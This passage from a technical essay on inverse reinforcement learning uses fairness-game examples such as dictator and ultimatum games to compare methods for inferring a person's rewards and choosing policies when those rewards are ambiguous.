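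Their algorithm, Rob-ReL, solves the easier problem of estimating how strongly a person prefers one given policy to another. With both policies fixed, the difference in value is linear in the reward. The algorithm finds the largest and smallest possible differences and reports the midpoint. In the sponsor's game, the advantage of always keeping over always splitting is between −22.5 and 27.5, so the algorithm would report 2.5, with an error of at most 25. In their own simulation, a person had preferences about objects on a road, and six pieces of feedback left the difference between −0.62 and 1.02. The algorithm reported 0.2, and the true value was 0.39. Using an arbitrary reward that fitted the feedback could have caused an error of 1.64, twice the algorithm's maximum of 0.82. Both ranges include zero, so in neither case do the data show which policy the person prefers.

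Imitation in the original setting is also easier, because the machine can measure its loss against the person's own policy instead of the best policy. Lazzati and Metelli point out that several older imitation algorithms are worst-case methods of this kind. A machine that matches the person's occupancy measure does exactly as well as the person under every reward.

### Averaging over the rewards

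*Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) divides methods for generalising behaviour to new settings into three groups. Best-case methods, which include the most popular IRL algorithms, plan with any reward that fits the data. They succeed if that reward happens to be the right one, but they have often failed to generalise in experiments. Worst-case methods use minimax regret, and average-case methods minimise expected regret under a prior.

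Averaging needs much less computation than minimax regret. Expected regret is the average value of the best policy for each reward, minus the value of the chosen policy under the average reward. The first term doesn't depend on the machine's choice, so the machine can average the rewards once and plan as if the result were the true reward. If every β from 0 to 1/2 is equally likely, keeping is worth 7.5 on average. Always keeping is then worth 75, more than the 72.5 for always splitting.

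The table compares the three rules in the sponsor's game, using the original Fehr-Schmidt utility. Another normalisation could change the results, as in the single game.

| Rule | Policy | Value at β = 0 | Value at β = 1/4 | Value at β = 1/2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uniform average | Always keep | 100 | 75 | 50 |
| Minimax regret | Split with probability 7.6% until the first split, then always | 87.6 | 73.9 | 60.1 |
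| Maximin | Always split | 72.5 | 72.5 | 72.5 |

Without a formula such as Fehr and Schmidt's, the designer needs a prior over the rewards for every state and action. The usual prior treats all reward functions with values between −1 and 1 as equally likely. Lazzati and Metelli show that this prior favours some policies before the machine has any data.

Their example has two states with two actions each. In state 1, the agent can stay or move to state 2. State 2 has no exit, so the agent chooses which of two rewards to collect there. When the agent is very patient, staying in state 1 is best only if its reward is higher than both rewards in state 2. The three rewards are drawn independently from the same range, so each is equally likely to be the highest, and staying is best with probability 1/3. Of the four deterministic policies, the two that stay are each optimal with probability 1/6,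 and the two that leave are each optimal with probability 1/3. Leaving is optimal more often because it gives the agent two chances of a high reward.

### A prior that treats policies equally

The replacement prior puts fixed limits on the values V and advantages A instead of on the rewards themselves, and is uniform over all rewards that meet those limits. For optimal demonstrators, it adjusts the limit on V so that every deterministic policy gets the same total probability.

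This makes the average reward, or centroid, easy to calculate. Suppose an optimal demonstrator visits every state. V is equally likely to be positive or negative, so it averages to zero. A is always zero for the demonstrator's actions. For every other action, A is spread evenly between −C and 0, where C is the limit, so it averages −C/2. The average reward is therefore zero for the demonstrator's actions and −C/2 for all others, which can be rescaled to 1 and 0. In a state the demonstrator never visited, every action gets a reward of 1 divided by the number of actions.

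For the two noisy models of behaviour, the choice probabilities determine A completely, and only V has to be averaged out. These results assume that the person reaches every state. In the table, π(a|s) is the probability that the person takes action a in state s. In the example, the person keeps with probability 0.8 and splits with probability 0.2.

| Behavioural model | Centroid in visited states | Keep | Split |
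| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Optimal (the person always keeps) | 1 for the person's action, 0 for others | 1 | 0 |
| Maximum entropy | log π(a\|s) | −0.22 | −1.61 |
| Boltzmann-rational | log of π(a\|s) divided by the highest probability in s | 0 | −1.39 |

A machine can estimate all three from demonstrations alone, without knowing the transition function. If the demonstrator is optimal, the demonstrations only need to include every state that the person visits. If there are 100 such states and each appears in at least 10 per cent of demonstrations, 76 demonstrations are enough to get the centroid exactly right with 95 per cent probability. Planning with the correct centroid in the original setting gives a policy that is optimal under the person's true reward.

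The case for using centroids in a new setting is weaker. Lazzati and Metelli show that a prior which treats policies equally in the original setting may favour some in another. They present the prior as a mathematical tool for choosing a policy and do not assume that people's rewards follow it. They also acknowledge that Fu, Luo and Levine considered the maximum-entropy version in 2017 and found that it could cause errors in new environments.

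### Repeating the person's actions

Lazzati and Metelli illustrated the method on a 10-by-10 grid, where an agent could move in four directions or stay put. The demonstrator moved right for a few steps and stopped. The new setting reversed the controls, so the action "right" moved the agent left. Some versions also changed the starting cell or the discount rate, or made certain cells off limits.

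The centroid policies largely replayed the demonstrator's actions. They resembled a policy that matches the original occupancy measure as closely as possible, except that they weighted all visited cells equally instead of giving more weight to those the demonstrator visited most. The centroid rewards the action itself, whatever its new effect. If the demonstrator wanted to reach a particular cell, repeating "right" with reversed controls would be wrong. The simulations show how the method behaves, but comparing it with a policy that copies actions cannot show that it serves the demonstrator's goals.

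In the dictator game, the same property makes the centroid useless for predicting the effect of a new multiplier. Suppose the state is "10 units to divide" and the actions are "keep" and "split". For a person who kept everything at m = 1, keeping gets a reward of 1 and splitting gets 0. The multiplier doesn't appear in these rewards, so the machine keeps everything at every m. At m = 9, splitting would leave each player with 9 units, and keeping would be better only for a β below 0.1. If β were 1/2, the person would lose 4 units of utility because the machine kept everything. If the person had instead split at m = 1, the machine would still split at m = 1/9. That would leave each player with 1 unit, and would be better than keeping only for a β above 0.9.

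Including m in the state does not help much. The person never played at m = 3, so both actions there get 1/2. In the sponsor's game, the machine can earn 1 in every round by keeping everything at m = 1, so it never shares. If it started at m = 3, it would keep everything there too, to return to m = 1.

The advice also depends on how the designer labels the actions. A person who gave away 5 units at m = 1 might have chosen "give 5" or "split equally". At m = 3, giving 5 leaves the giver with 5 and the recipient with 15, while splitting equally leaves both with 7.5.

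The averaging step is not the problem, because it works with any prior. With the Fehr-Schmidt formula and a uniform prior on β from 0 to 1/2, averaging recommends keeping when m is below 3 and splitting when m is above 3. The formula links the choice at one price of giving to the choice at another, which the centroid does not do. Lazzati and Metelli designed their method for cases where nobody knows such a link, so any recommendation for a new m has to come from the prior.

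### Doing better on every measure

A policy can sometimes improve on people's decisions even when we don't know how they weigh different aims. If it does better on every relevant measure, it is better for any positive weights on those measures. Syed and Schapire (2007) used this idea for imitation learning. *Superhuman Fairness* (Memarrast, Vu and Ziebart, 2023) applied it to classifiers that make yes-or-no predictions about people.

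They used four measures, one of which was the error rate. The other three measured differences between groups:

- Demographic parity compares the shares of people who get a positive prediction.
- Equalized odds compares the rates of true and false positives.
- Predictive rate parity compares how often positive and negative predictions turn out to be right.

A classifier usually cannot satisfy all the fairness criteria at once, so most methods require the designer to specify a trade-off. Memarrast and colleagues instead assume that human decisions reflect a reasonable trade-off but contain mistakes. They train the classifier to beat as many sets of human decisions as possible on all four measures together.

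The training penalty for each measure is

max(0, α_k × (classifier's score − reference score) + 1)

where lower scores are better. It is zero only if the classifier wins by at least 1/α_k. For example, if α_k is 50, the classifier needs a margin of 0.02. With a group difference of 0.03, it incurs no penalty against a reference of 0.06 but a penalty of 0.5 against a reference of 0.04. The method learns each α_k (which is unrelated to the Fehr-Schmidt α) along with the classifier.

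The experiments used two standard datasets. Adult has 45,222 records for predicting whether a household earns more than $50,000 a year, with groups based on gender. COMPAS has 6,172 records for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, with groups based on race. Existing fairness algorithms, not people, produced the reference decisions, with 50 sets for each dataset. In the noisy version, the researchers flipped 20 per cent of the outcomes and group labels before running these algorithms. The table shows the percentage of reference sets that each method beat on all four measures.

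| Method | Adult | Adult, noisy | COMPAS | COMPAS, noisy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Superhuman fairness | 96 | 100 | 100 | 98 |
| Joint optimisation of the three fairness measures | 42 | 0 | 18 | 18 |
| Adjusting predictions for demographic parity | 16 | 86 | 100 | 80 |
| Adjusting predictions for equalized odds | 0 | 66 | 100 | 88 |
| Robust training, with either of those two criteria | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

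The advantage is clearest on Adult. On COMPAS without noise, both methods that adjust predictions also beat every reference set, and each scored better than the new method on three of the four measures. The references may have been easy to beat, because the algorithms behind them learned from only a quarter of the data, while the competing methods learned from half. Memarrast and colleagues planned to test the approach on real human decisions and with more measures. They warn that if the original decisions were not well intentioned, a classifier could beat them on every measure and still be unfair.

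For the giver who kept everything, the approach cannot settle what to do at m = 3. Keeping leaves the giver with more money and splitting is more equal, so neither option is better on both measures. The approach could help someone who gives away 5 units at m = 3, because giving 2.5 would leave the giver with more money and a smaller gap. But if this person also cares about how much the recipient gets, the machine would improve the two listed measures while worsening a third that was left out.

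## Which further data would settle the choice

A person who kept all 10 units in the standard dictator game could have any β from 0 up to 1/2, and at m = 3 the best policy depends on whether β is below or above 1/4. Another observation can settle the choice only if people with β below 1/4 would act differently in the observed situation from people with β above 1/4. More generally, even if an observation shrinks the identified set, it is useful for a given deployment only if it can separate rewards that have different best policies there.

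The table shows what one more dictator choice would reveal if this person maximises utility exactly. Regret and gain are in units of the original Fehr-Schmidt utility. The regret column gives the regret after the less helpful answer, under the minimax regret rule. The gain column gives the gain if every β from 0 to 1/2 is equally likely.

| m in the new choice | If the person keeps 10 | If the person shares equally | Worst-case regret at m = 3 | Average gain at m = 3 |
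| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | Nothing new | Cannot happen | 1.25 | 0 |
| 2 | β below 1/3, still open | β above 1/3, so share | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| 3 | β below 1/4, so keep | β above 1/4, so share | 0 | 0.63 |
| 5 | β below 1/6, so keep | β above 1/6, still open | 0.63 | 0.56 |

At m = 0.5, only someone with a β above 2/3 would share, so this person would certainly keep the money and the choice would tell us nothing new. A choice at m = 2 settles the matter only if the person shares. It is still almost as valuable on average as a choice at m = 3, because someone who keeps the money at m = 2 probably has a β below 1/4.

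The best question to ask is the one the machine will face. If that is impossible, for instance because the deployment setting does not exist yet, choices at m = 2 and m = 5 would be a reasonable substitute. Even if neither settled the matter, β would have to lie between 1/6 and 1/3, and the worst-case regret would be 0.42.

### Why shrinking the set is the wrong target

Suppose α is also unknown and could be anything from 0 to 4. An ultimatum offer of 4 units out of 10 separates values of α above 2 from those below, so it removes half of the set whether the offer is accepted or rejected. A dictator choice at m = 2 is guaranteed to remove only a third. An observer who wanted the smallest set would therefore choose the ultimatum offer. But α has no effect on the dictator's choice at m = 3, so even learning α exactly, which would reduce the area of the set to zero, would not help settle the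 decision.

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the volume of the set as their criterion. When an observer can choose only from a limited list of environments, their algorithm picks the one certain to remove the most volume. This suits their goal of finding the reward itself. *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (2024) describes a similar approach as the state of the art for choosing comparison questions: asking the question that should most reduce uncertainty about the reward's parameters. It credits Wilde and colleagues with showing that this may be the wrong objective if the observer wants something else.

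*Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that chooses questions by their effect on the policy. The method keeps a list of policies that could plausibly be best, finds the two whose difference in value is most uncertain, and asks the question that should reveal most about that difference. In the paper's example, a robot has four moves in which to collect food and can ask a person to rate a cherry, a pear, an apple and some corn. Both plausible routes pass the cherry and neither reaches the pear, so the robot needs to ask only about the apple and the corn.

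Choosing the questions whose answers are hardest to predict can fail completely. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) describes a grid world with a "jail" that the agent can never leave. All actions there are equally good, so a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator picks among them at random. An earlier method by Kweon and colleagues collects demonstrations where actions are hardest to predict, so it can keep collecting them from the jail forever.

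### One person in several settings

Amin and Singh divide the ambiguity of a reward into two parts. Differences of scale and zero point are "representational". No experiment can remove them, but they don't change the best policy in any environment. All other ambiguity is "experimental". For example, an agent in a maze that always takes the shortest path to x may also like y, which lies on the way. An observer can find out whether it does by moving the walls.

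If the observer can design any environment, a few are enough to estimate the rewards closely. Amin and Singh's algorithm first finds the best and worst states by offering the agent choices between pairs of states. It then has the agent choose between each remaining state and a gamble on the best and worst states, adjusting the odds until it has located the state's reward. Because one environment can test many states at once, about 20 environments would locate the rewards of 100 states to within 1 per cent of the range between the worst and best rewards.

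Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, get a similar result by adding known rewards to a task. In the standard dictator game, an experimenter could pay both players a bonus for an equal split, and the person would share if the bonus exceeded 5 − 10β. Ten well-chosen bonuses would locate β to within 0.0005. But the first, a bonus of 2.5, shows whether β is above 1/4. The other nine would help only if the machine also had to act at other multipliers.

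They also study a machine that cannot choose its tasks. It proposes a policy for each task, and the person corrects it only if the policy would lose more than some tolerance ε. The machine acts on the centre of the set of reward parameters that are still possible, so each correction removes a large part of that set. The number of corrections is at most of order d² log(d/ε), where d is the number of unknown reward parameters. In the giver's case, the machine would act on the midpoint of the range for β, and each correction would at least halve that range. With a tolerance of 0.1 units, the person would correct the machine at most five times, however many multipliers it faced and in whatever order.

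These results assume exact maximisation. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove a counterpart for the maximum-entropy model. One environment leaves the reward open to potential shaping, but a second one with different transitions or a different discount rate usually removes this ambiguity. If w and w̃ are functions of the state, the pair of environments is "value-distinguishing" when

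w(s) − γE[w(s′)] = w̃(s) − γ̃E[w̃(s′)] for every state and action

holds only if w or w̃ is constant. The tildes mark the second environment. Policies from two such environments determine the reward up to an added constant, provided it depends only on the state and the action.

A person who usually shares with a partner who remembers the last round could be motivated by fairness or reputation. To help distinguish them, the observer can also watch this person with a partner who remembers nothing. The right side of the equation then has the same value for sharing and keeping, so the left side must too. That requires w to be the same in good and bad standing, so the condition holds. In the Boltzmann model with λ = 1, a fair-minded person would share with the forgetful partner 73 per cent of the time, while a person who cares about reputation would share less than 1 per cent of the time.

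Cao and colleagues warn that errors in the estimated policies matter a lot if the two environments are nearly alike. With a partner who forgets one time in 100, the two motives predict sharing rates of 73.1 and 71.9 per cent, and telling the motives apart would take about 5,000 rounds.

They also show that one environment can be enough if the game has a known end and the reward stays the same throughout. Reputation is worth nothing in the last round, so someone who cares only about money and reputation should stop sharing then.

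The theorem also covers two people with different discount rates, but only if they have the same reward. People differ so much in how they treat others that this assumption is hard to defend for fairness, so watching the same person twice is safer.

### Different kinds of data

Observers can also combine different kinds of data, as researchers did by asking senders in the investment game about their beliefs or by changing a proposer's alternatives to separate motives. Skalse and colleagues prove that if each of two sources lets an observer distinguish some reward functions that the other does not, combining them leaves less ambiguity than either source alone. They add that most of the sources they studied have similar ambiguity within one environment, so data from a second environment may help more than a second kind of data from the first.

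Reducing ambiguity does not always improve the decision. Ultimatum responses and dictator gifts meet the theorem's condition, since the responses concern α and the gifts concern β. Yet for a dictator game at m = 3, using both sources leads to no better a decision than using the gifts alone.

It does help when the decision involves both parameters. Suppose the machine must choose between an equal split of 5 units each and a coin toss that gives one player 12 and the other 4. The coin toss is worth 8 − 4α − 4β, so it is better when α + β is below 3/4. If a person accepts an ultimatum offer of 1, their α is at most 1/8, and if they keep everything as a dictator, their β is below 1/2. Neither fact settles the choice alone, but together they imply that α + β is below 5/8, so the machine should choose the coin toss.

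### Several imperfect demonstrators

Sometimes the only available demonstrations come from people who share a goal but pursue it imperfectly. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, do not model these people's mistakes. Instead, they assume that someone can declare a limit ε on how much each demonstrator loses compared with the best policy. A reward fits a demonstrator with occupancy measure d if

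(value of the best policy) − r·d ≤ ε

and the feasible set contains every reward that fits all the demonstrators. As with a single optimal demonstrator, all the conditions are linear.

Suppose two assistants have each made a choice for the giver at m = 3. One kept everything and lost at most 0.5 units of utility compared with the best choice, so β is at most 0.30. The other gave 2.5 and lost at most 1 unit, so β is at least 0.15. Together, these bounds reduce the worst-case regret from 1.25 to 0.33, even though we don't know which assistant was right.

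A new demonstrator shrinks the set exactly when the declared limit is below the largest loss that this person's behaviour could cause under any reward still in the set. An assistant who kept everything at m = 0.5 would add nothing, since this is the best choice under every remaining β. Kim and colleagues also give a simpler sufficient condition:

ε < (share of visits to new state-action pairs) / (number of pairs already visited)

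This is very demanding. If earlier demonstrators visited 100 pairs and the new one spends half the time elsewhere, ε must be below 0.005 when the rewards are scaled to sum to one. Even a demonstrator who shrinks the set may not help choose a policy.

Two theorems bound the gap, which measures how far the feasible set is from the rewards that make the truly optimal policy optimal. The gap is the most that this policy could lose under any reward in the set.

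- If some weighted mixture of the demonstrators behaves almost optimally, the gap is at most the distance between the mixture's occupancy measure and the optimal one, plus the mixture's average ε. The distance is the sum of absolute differences, so a mixture that misplaces 5 per cent of its visits and has an average ε of 0.02 gives a gap of at most 0.12.
- The demonstrators can also all be poor, if they are poor in different ways. For every reward under which the optimal policy would lose more than δ, some demonstrator must rule that reward out. The theorem guarantees this if the demonstrator's loss is within δ of the declared limit under some reference reward that makes the optimal policy optimal, and if moving from there to the wrong reward favours the optimal policy over the demonstrator. The gap is then at most δ.

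A gap of zero does not mean that every reward in the set is useful, since a constant reward always fits. Kim and colleagues therefore select the reward that most favours the demonstrators over a poor baseline policy. (Reward centroids are another way to pick one.)

The experiment tested the method on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals that could serve as shortcuts. In one version, each new demonstrator knew one more portal than the last, so the twentieth was optimal. In the other, each demonstrator knew only one portal, different from everyone else's. The table shows how much the optimal policy would lose under the recovered reward, averaged over 20 random maps.

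| Demonstrators and method | 1 demonstrator | 20 demonstrators |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Increasing skill, feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Increasing skill, maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| One portal each, feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| One portal each, maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

The maximum-entropy method fits what demonstrators do most often, so when most of them miss a portal, it misses the portal too. The feasible set can use the behavior of the one demonstrator who knows about the portal. But a constant reward would get a perfect score of zero on this measure. A more useful test would be to plan with the recovered reward and measure the plan's loss under the true reward, preferably on a changed map.

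The language-model experiment used Qwen2.5-1.5B and arithmetic problems that required one to five calls to tools such as "add" and "divide". Each of five scripted demonstrators wrote the name of one tool and put "unknown" in place of the others. The trained model scored a correct answer above one with a single wrong tool name 63.7 per cent of the time with one demonstrator and 75.2 per cent with five. The maximum-entropy method averaged 32.3 per cent, worse than guessing.

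### When a declared limit is wrong

The guarantees assume that no declared limit excludes a target reward. A limit that is too low can exclude one without any warning, whereas a limit that is too high is safe but less informative. If the giver's β is really 0.4, the assistant who kept everything lost 1.5 units, not 0.5. The machine would still find a set from 0.15 to 0.30, give 0.83 units and report a regret of at most 0.33, although the true regret is 1.

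Contradictory data can expose the mistake. If a third assistant shared at m = 1.5 and lost at most 0.5 units, β would have to be at least 0.35, and no reward would fit all three assistants. But the limits may still be wrong even when some reward fits all the data.

Kim and colleagues suggest tuning unknown limits by starting high and lowering them while checking performance on held-out data. In both experiments they used 0.1 for every demonstrator, even when the demonstrators' skill varied widely, so we can learn little from the results about how well people could declare such limits. The limits also depend on the scale of the reward. If the first assistant lost at most 0.5 units of the utility divided by 1 − β, the upper limit on β would be 0.286 instead of 0.30.

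### When to stop collecting data

Trinh, Chen and Brown (2024), in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let a robot decide when it has seen enough. The robot starts with a prior over rewards and updates it after each demonstration. It then draws many rewards from the result and calculates, for each,

normalised regret = (best value − robot's value) / (best value − value of acting at random)

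The robot stops asking when the 95th percentile of these numbers, plus a margin for sampling error, is below a chosen threshold.

Earlier theoretical bounds were far too loose for this, as they would have required between 1.6 and 3.7 million demonstrations to guarantee a normalised regret of 0.1 on the same grid worlds. In a study with 11 people, Trinh and colleagues' robot stopped after seeing demonstrations in 22 per cent of the states of a grid world and 25 per cent of those in a driving task. A rule that waited for the policy to stop changing needed 45 and 69 per cent respectively. Participants rated the resulting policies slightly higher on average, but the difference was not statistically significant. In simulations, the robot needed about 13 per cent fewer states when it could choose where to ask.

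Normalising the regret can hide the size of a loss in small problems. If the machine can only keep 10 units or share equally, the normalised regret is 0 for the right choice and 2 for the wrong one, however small the loss. A Boltzmann-rational person with β = 0.24 and λ = 1 would keep the money at m = 3 only 52.5 per cent of the time. The machine would need about 1,100 choices to be 95 per cent confident that keeping was right, although sharing would leave this person only 0.1 units worse off. It would need about 90 if it could stop once it was 95 per cent confident of losing less than 0.25 units.

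Bajgar and colleagues' later method uses regret without this normalisation. It seeks a "probably approximately correct" policy, one that loses no more than ε with probability at least 1 − δ. For each state, the method considers three possibilities: no other action is better than the machine's choice, another is better by less than ε(1 − γ), or another is better by more. Losses below ε(1 − γ) at every step add up to at most ε, so the machine can ignore them. The method then requests the demonstration that should reveal most about which possibility holds. Bajgar and colleagues prove bounds on the expected number of demonstrations, which they describe as the first such guarantee for a method that chooses which demonstrations to request and learns from imperfect demonstrators.

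In both methods, the machine's confidence depends on the prior as well as the data. Suppose its data include only choices at m = 1, and the person always keeps the money. With a uniform prior on β, the 95th percentile of regret from keeping everything at m = 3 stays at 2.25 units, so the machine rightly continues to request other data. With Fehr and Schmidt's 1999 distribution as the prior, keeping everything has no regret, and the machine would stop without data on any choice that could distinguish the two policies.

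### The price of another question

Without more data, the minimax regret rule limits the giver's loss to 1.25 units per decision at m = 3. Suppose that asking the person to choose at m = 3 takes time and effort worth 5 units of utility. Asking is then worthwhile if the machine will make more than four such decisions, judged by the worst-case loss, or more than eight, judged by the average gain of 0.63. If the utility is divided by 1 − β, the worst-case threshold falls to three.

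With the answer, the designer would also not have to choose a scale, since the remaining candidates would agree. This makes the question more useful when nobody can justify a particular normalisation. A question about α, or a choice at m = 0.5, would not be worth asking. Regan and Boutilier's results suggest that a few useful questions can be enough even in large problems.

The machine could also act first and learn from corrections, as in Amin and colleagues' scheme. The giver would make at most five corrections, after mistakes that lose at most 2.5, 1.25, 0.63, 0.31 and 0.16 units, or less than 5 in total. After that, no decision at any multiplier would lose more than 0.1. The total loss is small if spread over many decisions, but the person has to check every decision and notice each serious mistake. Amin and colleagues say that a loss the person fails to notice arguably should not count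 as a mistake, but that is hard to accept when the machine is giving away the person's money.

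## Why agreement across the set can still mislead

If every reward in the identified set recommends the same action in the deployment setting, that action can still be wrong, because the true reward may lie outside the set. The set contains only rewards that fit the assumed behavioural model and utility formula, and either could be wrong. Even when the action is right, agreement about it does not help with other uses of the reward, such as measuring how much a person gains from a change or deciding for several people at once.

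### When the true reward is outside the set

Suppose a person rejects 2 units out of 10 from a proposer who could have offered 5. An observer who considers only Fehr-Schmidt utilities concludes that α is above 1/3. A machine must then respond to the same offer on this person's behalf, but this time a computer has drawn the offer at random. Fehr-Schmidt utility depends only on the payoffs, so rejecting is still optimal under every utility in the set, and its worst-case regret within the set is zero.

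But the person may care about intentions, as many responders in the small ultimatum games seemed to. In Falk and Fischbacher's model, accepting is worth 2 − 48ρf more than rejecting, where f is the intention factor. A person with ρ = 0.1 rejects the human offer, for which f is 1. If f falls to 0.2 for a random offer, accepting is worth 1.04 more than rejecting, so the machine has made the wrong choice.

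Such people may be common. In those games, the rejection rate for (8, 2) was 44.4 per cent when the proposer could have avoided that offer and 18 per cent when the proposer had no alternative. If everyone who rejects the unavoidable offer would also reject the avoidable one, about three in five of those who reject the avoidable offer would accept it if it were unavoidable.

More offers from human proposers would narrow the range for α, but every remaining value would still lead to a recommendation to reject, so the mistake would stay hidden. We can sometimes detect a wrong formula because no parameter value fits the data, as with the responders who shrank offers of different sizes, but finding a value that fits does not confirm the formula.

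### Preferences or mistakes

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) makes a more general argument by splitting behaviour into a reward R and a planner p, a function that turns any reward into a policy. The planner contains all of a person's skill, biases and bad habits. A pair (p, R) fits a person with policy π if p(R) = π.

Even if the observer already knows the person's whole policy π and the environment, any reward fits, because there is always a planner that ignores its reward and outputs π. The table shows five pairs of planner and reward that fit a giver who keeps all 10 units in the standard dictator game. The last column shows what a machine would do in the same game if it maximised each reward.

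| Reward | Planner | Machine's choice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fehr-Schmidt utility with β = 0.2 | Takes the best action | Keeps 10 |
| Zero for everything | Keeps the money whatever the reward | Anything |
| 1 for keeping 10, 0 for anything else | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | Keeps 10 |
| −1 for keeping 10, 0 for anything else | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | Gives something away |
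| The negative of Fehr-Schmidt utility with β = 0.2 | Takes the worst action | Gives all 10 away |

Ambiguity is usually harmless when the behavioural model is correct and the machine stays in the setting that produced the data, but here the candidates conflict even in that setting. Watching the person in more environments might not help, because a planner can be wrong in all of them. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore add this as a third, worse kind of ambiguity to Amin and Singh's two.

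They also use a theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever the machine does, some reward gives it at least half of the largest possible regret. With two actions and rewards between −1 and 1, that maximum is 2. A machine that tosses a coin could still have an expected regret of 1, and one that picks one action outright could have a regret of 2.

The natural response is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of something. They argue that this measure favours the wrong pairs:

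1. Any pair that fits can generate the policy, by applying the planner to the reward. So no pair can be much simpler than the policy.
2. A short program can turn the policy into any of the pairs in the second, third and fourth rows of the table. These pairs are therefore about as simple as a pair can be.
3. A realistic pair must also specify people's biases. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A realistic planner would have to get the size of that effect right for chocolate and for wine.

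The third step is a conjecture, and there is a good objection to it. A realistic pair is complicated, but so is human behaviour, and the shortest program that reproduces that behaviour might work by representing what people want and how they pursue it. In that case the realistic pair would be as simple as any other. One answer is that the realistic pair also specifies which choices are mistakes, and nobody has found a short way to extract this from behaviour alone. Nobody can compute the program lengths, so the dispute is unresolved.

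The pair in the last row is harder to dismiss, because negating both the reward and the planner in a realistic pair adds only a few symbols. Two rewards that predict the same behaviour can still lead a machine to do opposite things. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up to the paper, contrasts this with two theories that always make the same predictions, where either will do for making predictions. The contrast answers a critic who might object that physicists could negate their theories in a similar way and have never been troubled by this. Another follow-up, *preferences as an instinctive stance*, likewise argues that we attribute preferences to people in order to satisfy them, not to predict what they will do.

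If the two negations take five extra bits to describe, a simplicity prior would favour the ordinary reading by 32 to 1, and no observation of behaviour would change those odds. An observer can exclude the negated reward by assuming that people do better than chance at getting what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions "normative" because they concern what counts as rational and do not follow from observations. They infer that people must share many of these assumptions, since people often agree about what others want.

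People do not always agree on which choices are mistakes, though, and fairness experiments contain some of the harder cases. In Fehr and Schmidt's theory, rejecting an offer of 2 units out of 10 reflects a preference, but someone who thinks only money matters would call it a mistake. Bellemare and Sebald also made a normative assumption when they counted choosing the smaller of two sums for oneself as an error, though few people would reject that assumption.

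### Which modelling errors do harm

Skalse and Abate assume that every behavioural model is at least slightly wrong, because building an exact one would require answering many of the main questions of psychology. For the standard models, they derive exact conditions on how far real behaviour can depart from the model before it leads to faulty conclusions about the reward. In the case of the giver's choices, for example, different errors can have different effects.

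A giver with β = 0.6 can keep 10 units, which has a utility of 4, or share them equally, which has a utility of 5. In the Boltzmann model with λ = 1, this person shares 73 per cent of the time. An observer who wrongly assumes that λ = 2 will infer that sharing is better by 0.5 instead of 1. This error only rescales the reward, so the machine still shares.

The same error can do harm when the setting changes. The Fehr-Schmidt formula fixes the scale of the utility, so an advantage of 0.5 implies that β is 0.55. At m = 0.8, sharing is better only if β is above 0.556, so the machine would keep everything and the giver would lose 0.44 units.

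A mistake about the kind of error a person makes is worse. Suppose this giver keeps the money 60 per cent of the time because keeping is the default. A Boltzmann observer would estimate β at 0.46, so the machine would keep everything even in the original game. In a one-off choice, the observer will identify the best action as long as the person takes it more often than any other.

The observer may also be wrong about which options the giver had. If the giver could only keep everything or give everything away, anyone with a β below 1 would keep everything. An observer who thinks that an equal split was possible would then conclude that β is below 1/2. If β is really 0.8, a machine that keeps everything when it could split equally loses 3 units. Skalse and Abate cite Freedman and colleagues (2020), who found that errors about the available options can be catastrophic.

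In repeated games, assuming the wrong discount rate can lead a machine to infer the wrong motive. If a person shares for reputation, a machine that assumes the person ignores the future would have to attribute the sharing to fairness. It would then share with strangers too, and the person would lose 5 units each time.

More realistic behavioural models should help. Skalse and Abate report that Chan and colleagues (2021) found large errors in the inferred reward when the behavioural model was wrong, and smaller errors as the model improved. Another approach is to learn the behavioural model from data, but Shah and colleagues (2019) had considerable practical difficulty learning the model and the reward in separate steps.

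### Whether one fairness utility carries across games

Any prediction for a new game assumes that a person's α and β stay the same. Blanco, Engelmann and Normann (2011), in *A within-subject analysis of other-regarding preferences*, tested this by having the same 72 people play four games for up to £20 each. They played each game once, in every role, and learned nothing about other people's choices until the end, when they were paid for one game chosen at random.

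An ultimatum game provided each person's α. A modified dictator game provided β, through 21 choices between keeping £20 and giving both players £x, with x running from 0 to 20. A person is indifferent when x = 20(1 − β), so someone who turns down £9 each and accepts £10 each has a β between 0.5 and 0.55. This range is much narrower than the one from a standard dictator game. Eleven people gave answers that did not imply a single value for each parameter, and the researchers excluded them after checking that this did not affect the significance of the results.

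The other two games tested the predictions. In a prisoner's dilemma where one player moved first, mutual cooperation paid £14 each, and a second player who defected against a cooperator got £17 and left the other with £7. The second player should therefore cooperate with a cooperator if 14 is more than 17 − 10β, which means β is above 0.3. In a two-player public goods game, each pound contributed paid each player 70p, so the threshold for β is again 0.3 if the other player contributes everything.

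Blanco and colleagues found that the model predicted the overall distribution of choices quite well but often failed to predict individual choices. In one case, it had some success with individuals but failed for the group. A model can be accurate about a group even when it is wrong about many of its members. Suppose it predicts that people with a β above 0.3 will cooperate. If 60 per cent of people have such a β and 60 per cent cooperate, but the two are unrelated, the model will predict the rate of cooperation exactly but be right about only 52 per cent of individuals.

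The paper suggests that the model captures different motives in different games, and that these motives are only weakly correlated within a person. Random error could also explain some of the failures, since each person played each game only once.

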